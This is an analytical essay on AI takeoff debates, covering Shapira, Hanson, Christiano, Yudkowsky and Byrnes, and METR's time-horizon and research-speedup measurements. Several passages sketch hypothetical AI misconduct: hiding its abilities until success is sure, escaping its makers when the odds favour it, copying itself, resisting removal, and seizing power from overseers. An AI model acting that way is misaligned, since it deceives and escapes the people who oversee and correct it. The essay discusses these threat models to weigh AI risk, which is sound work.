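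When Hanson asked how an AI would get so far ahead, Shapira imagined a future GPT-10 that gives a business owner a script for making more money. The owner runs it, and the program has plans of its own that nobody can stop. Shapira thought such machines were very plausible within three to ten years, or perhaps twenty or thirty with luck. Hanson said he still couldn't see the connection with foom, and later suggested that Shapira should have written out his scenario beforehand. Hanson's complaint is fair, because the AI in the GPT-10 story is far ahead of everyone from the start, so the story can't show how it got there.

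### Brains passing notes

Shapira and Hanson's argument about growth rests on a disagreement about what made humans powerful. Hanson says it was culture, which he defines as the ability to watch others, work out what is worth copying and copy it successfully. He thinks a brain a quarter the size of ours might have been enough for this, and that apes with culture could have done science. Shapira had offered him a three-level ranking from the 2008 debate. The top level contained the great optimizers, natural selection and the human brain, with AI expected to join them. The middle level contained improvements to how these work, such as sex, writing and science, and the bottom level contained particular inventions like the light bulb. Shapira put culture on the middle level, but Hanson saw no reason why it shouldn't be at the top, beside natural selection.

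Shapira sees culture as only "multiple brains passing notes", and somebody's brain still has to understand each note. An ape that copied physicists perfectly would not come up with relativity. Einstein came up with special relativity and, ten years later, general relativity, and Shapira finds it odd to describe that as a culture accumulating innovations. He adds that someone in 1970 could have credited human skill at chess to books of openings and generations of study. AlphaZero later passed that level from the rules alone.

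Both examples are weaker than they look. Einstein worked from Maxwell's equations and needed geometry that mathematicians had developed decades earlier. Chess has exact rules and lets a computer easily play millions of practice games, which few real problems do.

Hanson's definition also has a weakness, because working out what is worth copying is already a large part of what most people mean by intelligence. When Shapira asked why evolution kept enlarging the brain, Hanson suggested that being clever about social rivals brought big returns. In his commentary, Shapira asked why the same cleverness wouldn't also help in designing better tools.

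Language models provide some evidence for both Hanson's view and Shapira's. The models got most of their knowledge from human writing, as Hanson's view would lead one to expect. But a single model takes in far more of that writing than any person could read in a lifetime, so an AI doesn't need a society around it to inherit a culture.

### Seven assumptions

Hanson also has a more direct reason for putting doom below 1%. He thinks the foom story needs many separate things to go wrong. Shapira's commentary lists seven:

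1. A weak system rapidly improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor and stop it.
3. Its new abilities cover a broad range of fields.
4. It has goals and plans, and acts on them.
5. It does not obey its makers.
6. Its values have moved away from theirs.
7. No other AI notices and opposes its grab for power.

If each of the seven elements has a 50% chance and all are independent, the chance of the whole story is 1 in 128, or just under 0.8%. The 50% is Shapira's illustration of the argument. Hanson said only that each element was "kind of unlikely".

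Shapira called this a known trick. He said anybody can make a claim look improbable by cutting it into enough pieces, and he could do the same to the claim that things will go well. AI companies would need excellent security, regulators would have to be able to pause at the right moment, and so on. His example doesn't quite work, because good security might be enough even if regulators are useless, whereas the story Hanson describes fails if any one of the seven items on his list does.

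His other, much stronger objection is that the seven are linked. If an AI has improved by orders of magnitude and wants something its makers don't, monitoring has probably already failed. As an illustration, suppose that rapid improvement, broad ability and changed values are independent and have a 50% chance each, and that each of the other four then has an 80% chance given the ones before it. The total is about 5%, more than six times the 0.8% we get by treating all seven as independent. For the total to reach 50% by this route alone, the seven would need to average a chance of about 91% each, given the ones before.

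Hanson had told Shapira that if the seven assumptions come together, Shapira should name the underlying event that causes them all. Shapira's answer is superintelligence. That explains why overseers and weaker AIs would fail to stop such an AI, and why its abilities would be broad. It doesn't explain the first assumption, which is the foom, or why the AI's values would differ from its makers', which needs a separate argument about how people train AI.

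### The two cruxes

Shapira ended his commentary with two cruxes, meaning beliefs that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about them. One is whether a single mind can become a vastly better optimizer than humanity (he now calls this ability outcome steering). Shapira thinks intelligence is one quantity that can rise very fast inside one system, and he cites as evidence the room for improvement beyond the brain and how quickly the brain evolved. Hanson agrees that there is enormous room for greater capacity, but he doubts that anyone can separate "intelligence" from the general capacity of a whole economy and increase it by itself.

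Hanson told AI Impacts that his view might shift if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or especially if he saw important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates. If Babcock is right that transformers brought a thousandfold gain over the previous design, that would be evidence of the first kind, although the years of smaller refinements that followed also fit Hanson's view.

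Their other main disagreement is over whether economic data would show the danger in time. Hanson told Shapira he would become concerned if machines began taking over job tasks much faster than the trend, and if the revenue of the companies supplying those machines also rose well above trend. He expects the acceleration to take about five years, not a weekend. He also sees little use in preparing much earlier. In 2023 he wrote that people in 1500 could have done almost nothing about twentieth-century weapons. He also fears that early regulation would stop AI altogether, as he thinks regulation largely stopped nuclear power.

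Shapira compares people waiting for job data to tigers watching the Industrial Revolution. The tigers could have seen the human economy speeding up and would have had a few decades to respond, but a species adapts through its genes over hundreds of thousands of years, which he estimates made them a thousand times too slow. He says they needed to act when the first humans sat round a fire telling stories, and he thinks we are already past the equivalent point with AI.

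The weak part of the analogy is that tigers couldn't understand what they were seeing or coordinate a response. Hanson made much the same point when he said that other species had very little ability to monitor threats and coordinate. Humans are also building the AI themselves, and governments can pass laws in months if they're frightened enough. The comparison of speeds still holds, though. A five-year warning is useful to a government that needs two years to act, but nearly useless if the government spends the first four arguing over whether the trend is real. For this reason, Shapira's other comparison, with the early weeks of COVID, is better.

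Shapira also asked whether Hanson's method would have predicted the rise of humans a million years ago. Hanson thought an observer could have seen culture improving itself and expected growth to speed up, but might not have foreseen that it would speed up in steps. He conceded that someone tracking all mammals together could have overlooked humans, whose numbers doubled only every 250,000 years. He would avoid this problem by tracking the thing he cares about, which is jobs.

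In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, a blog post from about 2023, Hanson allowed that machines might displace most workers "relatively suddenly, and without much warning". By suddenly he meant something like the share of people in the labour force falling from over 35% to under 10% in less than ten years. He proposed letting workers buy assets that pay out only if this happens. At a risk of 1% a year, he estimated that covering a $30,000 wage would cost about $300 a year. The prices of these assets would also reflect how likely investors thought the event was, which could give a warning before any job figures did.

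But the jobs that matter most for foom are those of AI researchers, and there are few of them. If AI took over the work of twenty thousand researchers, it would affect about one in 8,500 of the roughly 170 million people in the American labour force. Recursive self-improvement could be well under way inside a handful of companies before national employment figures changed.

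## Why does Shapira expect a sudden break where Paul Christiano and others expect a smooth rise?

A takeoff that began inside a few AI companies might not show up in job figures. Paul Christiano thinks other signs would be hard to miss, because he expects weaker AI to transform the economy before superintelligence exists. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

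World output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, nearly seven times the present rate, so Christiano's takeoff is slow only compared with a foom. A clearer name is continuous takeoff, because slightly weaker systems come first and already change the world, without a sudden jump. A continuous takeoff can still be quick. In Tom Davidson's model, which Scott Alexander summarized on his blog Astral Codex Ten, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and is well past human level within another year. Alexander compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much lower than the one a millimetre away.

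### Worse versions come first

Christiano's main argument is that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, so somebody usually builds it earlier. He adds that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would still be powerful enough to change almost everything. If both claims are true, weaker AIs will have transformed the world before the most powerful one arrives. Christiano thought the history of technology supported this well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

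Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he wrote that before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. That mediocre AI would already make research faster, so progress would speed up in stages.

The rise of humans is awkward for Christiano's view, because our brains are built much like those of chimps, yet only we build spaceships. He answered that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology, so easy improvements in those skills could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and will take an easy improvement as soon as they find it. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to have a sales department, which few real companies would do, and then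 sells millions overnight once it opens one.

This weakens the argument from chimps a good deal, but a jump is still possible. Evolution missed some gains because nothing selected for them, but researchers can also miss a gain if the idea behind it is hard to think of. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Alexander.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay in online chats in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that great machines have precursors but denied that they need to have much effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none was a plane that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its business.

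Yudkowsky also thought the economy would react too slowly to give a warning. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. An AI planning something its makers would stop might also hide its abilities until it was sure of succeeding. He therefore expected the world economy to keep growing at an ordinary rate until everything ended abruptly.

Christiano also had examples of smooth progress, such as chess engines and ships, and neither man's list is enough to tell us what AI will do. But they made different predictions about the years before superintelligence. Investment in AI fits Christiano's view better. In June 2026 Prakash Narayanan, a host of the livestream that Shapira published as *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, estimated capital spending on AI at $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion over the next two years. Investors are spending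 that much because existing AI is already valuable. Economic growth, however, has so far stayed close to its old rate, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

If Shapira is roughly right about dates, a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would also have to begin soon. Suppose AI caused world output to double within a single year for the first time in 2032. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would already have to have doubled over a four-year period ending no later than 2031. Growth of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% in 2028 through 2031 would be enough, so growth could still look fairly normal in 2028 but not in 2030. Anyone who expects superintelligence by the early 2030s and sees no such growth by 2030 should expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if AI's abilities have risen smoothly.

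Shapira seems never to have answered Christiano's argument in detail, on his podcast or in his posts. His case for a jump resembles Yudkowsky's, and he makes it mostly by describing what current AI still can't do.

### "Something will snap"

Peter Clarke asked Shapira in June 2026 about the "country of geniuses in a data center" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says AI will become. Shapira replied that in some sense we already have one, but he thought its geniuses lacked a "final robustness core". They do a piece of work, then stall and wait for a person's next instruction.

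He expects engineers to remove this limit, either through many small patches or a new design. Once AI can steer events from beginning to end better than a human brain, he said, "Something will snap discontinuously." AI would then stop being reliably helpful and start copying itself, and humans would never regain control of it.

Shapira predicts a jump in what AI can do and a jump in how it behaves. The jump in behaviour could happen even if abilities rose smoothly. For example, an AI with a 60% chance of escaping its makers might wait, while a slightly more capable one with a 99% chance might try. This requires an AI that already has goals its makers don't share, so evidence that abilities can jump does little to support this second prediction.

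Shapira calls the resulting forecast the Icarus curve, after the Greek myth in which Icarus flies higher and higher until the sun melts the wax in his wings and he falls into the sea. Shapira thinks AI will bring better medicine, better software and faster growth right up until people lose control of it. He says he would be sorry to give up any of the AI models he uses. He answers "You can't extrapolate" when people ask him to show how present trends lead to doom.

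On the livestream with Narayanan and Nathan Labenz, Shapira accepted a comparison between us and a turkey that is fed well every day until the farmer kills it, and added that each of our days is also better than the last. He said there was no natural point when stopping would feel right. He said he would have favoured a pause three years earlier, and that since then "we kind of gambled and won".

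The Icarus curve is hard to test because it predicts the same thing as optimism until the fall. Another year of useful, obedient AI is therefore only weak evidence against it. If we treat Shapira's 10% chance of a foom in the next year as a constant yearly risk, and compare it with a theory on which foom never happens, each year without a foom would cut the odds on Shapira's theory by a tenth. It would take between six and seven such years to halve them.

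But sudden changes can sometimes be predicted. As Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, they measured the neutrons after adding each layer and worked out in advance which layer would start a chain reaction. They could do this because they knew from theory what to measure. Shapira would need a similar measure for AI, and the nearest equivalent is probably the share of AI research that still needs people. If that share kept shrinking while progress sped up only in proportion, and the AI continued to accept correction, his claim would lose support well before any disaster could settle it.

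In the 2025 conversation with Babcock, Liron Shapira wondered whether there might be a "takeoff threshold" when an AI can do anything better than a person over about two weeks. Such an AI might be able to complete any year-long project by splitting it into two-week pieces.

### Longer tasks

The graph that prompted this idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR also calculates a stricter horizon for an 80% success rate.

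METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

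One more doubling would bring the time horizon to two weeks. That wouldn't meet Shapira's condition, because succeeding at half of a set of software tasks is much less than beating people at everything. But if the trend continued, the horizon would reach about three months within another ten months. If AI could do three-month projects in most fields by then and still needed people to join those projects together, a two-week threshold would look wrong.

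The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis on LessWrong, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the present pace, that would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about four months.

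A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean the tasks get harder at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A sudden rise on METR's graph could partly reflect a range of task lengths where longer tasks are barely harder.

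So far the results favour Christiano's view of the run-up. Each generation of models has handled somewhat longer tasks than the one before, and people have used every generation. These results can't rule out a later break, because the graph measures success on tasks that somebody else has chosen and described, and Shapira's threshold is the point at which an AI no longer needs anyone to do that.

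METR's newer tests get closer to this. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI and had its staff judge the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but they can't automatically check whether a research idea is worth a year's work.

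### Paid work and research

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The best agent produced work at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

If that score rose to 44% within a year or so, it would look like a jump, but steady improvement could produce it. Suppose a project has twenty steps and one bad step spoils it. An agent that gets each step right 83% of the time will finish about 2.5% of projects. At 96%, it will finish about 44%. A gain of 13 percentage points in reliability would increase the number of projects the agent can finish more than seventeenfold.

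The arithmetic supports part of what Yudkowsky told Christiano, since a smooth change in a system can abruptly change how useful it is. It is also consistent with Christiano's view, because clients could buy the weaker version's work in the meantime. The index is little guide to what happens after 100%, because each project comes with a client and a brief, and an AI could complete all of them without being able to run a business.

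Research also depends on the kind of judgement that METR found lacking. One set of tests can't show whether that weakness is shrinking steadily, but the weakness might keep people in charge of research for some time after AI has taken over most of the labour. If a new training method then fixed it all at once, the effect would be large, because AI would already be doing most of the other work. Shapira expects something like that, while Christiano would expect the first such method to fix it only partly.

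The most direct evidence about recursive self-improvement in 2026 is a heavily redacted METR study from early November. According to Newsroom America's summary, AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That would be a big effect but not yet a runaway, because if the factor stayed at two, ten years of progress would take five.

Suppose AI does part of the research almost instantly and the rest takes as long as before. If that part is half of the work, research becomes twice as fast. At 90% it is ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. So even a steady rise in automation would produce a late and very steep rise in speed. This is probably the best argument for Shapira's threshold, and it doesn't require a jump in AI's abilities.

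But the last few points are likely to be the hardest. They include the judgements that METR found AI bad at and the wait for chips to run experiments. If waiting for chips takes a tenth of the time and nothing shortens it, research can never become more than ten times as fast. The speed of research in 2027 and 2028 should be more informative than another year of rising test scores. If AI keeps taking over more of the work and the speedup stays near twofold, something other than human labour is limiting the speed of research.

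### Byrnes and a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes thinks that measurements of today's models are mostly irrelevant. He expects a foom, but not from scaled-up language models. He thinks researchers haven't yet found the kind of learning algorithm the human brain uses, and that whoever finds it could go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence very quickly. In 2025 he guessed that over 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance saw language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

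If Byrnes is right, METR's graph could rise smoothly for years and then stop mattering, because a different kind of AI would overtake every model on it. Shapira relies on this possibility. At the end of the June livestream, he recommended his recent episode with Byrnes to anyone who wanted to know why the next kind of AI would break the trend. He said it would be "a reinforcement learning monster", not "another nice LLM" (large language model). Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding results, and Shapira fears that enough of it will make AI pursue results ruthlessly.

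But on the same stream Shapira described progress that seems to need no new kind of AI. He said that a few months earlier he would have called robustness the main weakness of all these models, because their mistakes piled up. Claude Fable seemed better at fixing its own errors. He thought teams of agents, with one managing the project and another checking quality, might solve the problem completely. If so, ordinary engineering would supply the last missing ability, as Christiano would expect, and there would be less reason to think that superintelligence requires a mysterious breakthrough.

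Christiano's argument also applies to a brain-like algorithm to some extent. The first version would probably work badly, and companies with enormous data centres would run it at great expense before anyone made it cheap. A small team would then be less likely to surprise the world, but it still could, since a poor version of the right idea might look like just another failed experiment. Byrnes's view will become less plausible if language models take over all AI research themselves, and more plausible if they stop improving at judgement while their other scores keep rising.

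### Losing control without a jump

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any foom. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does all of that better, each company and ministry has a good reason to hand over a little more to it, and people end up with no way to enforce their demands.

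Labenz asked Shapira on the livestream whether he expected this or a foom. Shapira described the Icarus curve but never quite chose. Earlier in the conversation he had said that human brains would end up "worthless at thinking" compared with AI. He thought this might take more than a year, but that ten or twenty years would probably be more than enough. He had told Clarke something similar, predicting that humans' lead would slip a little every day until they could never catch up.

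Neither remark requires a foom. Shapira had acknowledged this kind of scenario by July 2024, when he debated the software engineer Tilek Mamutov. The show notes on Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* recommend Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* as a slower path to doom "that doesn't require a Yudkowskian 'foom'".

In part of that essay, AI gets very good at achieving things people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, and drifts away from what they care about. In another part, some AI systems learn to seek influence because it helps them do well in training. Nobody can remove them without breaking things that society depends on, and eventually a crisis sets off more failures than people can repair. So even Christiano's gradual story can end suddenly, although the AI in it improves smoothly.

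A fast takeoff need not produce a single winner either. Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who puts P(doom) close to zero, told Shapira (2026) in *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, "I see a foom everywhere." He meant that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company were all improving so quickly that none could get far enough ahead to shut down the rest. He found this reassuring. Such close competition makes it less likely that one company or one AI will seize the world, but it doesn't stop people from handing control to all four.

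Shapira advises getting ready to pause, since nobody knows when stopping will become urgent. In a foom, preparations would have to be complete beforehand. Gradual disempowerment would leave years to act, but people would have to give up AI that was still making their lives better, and the companies and officials deciding whether to stop would already be relying on its advice.
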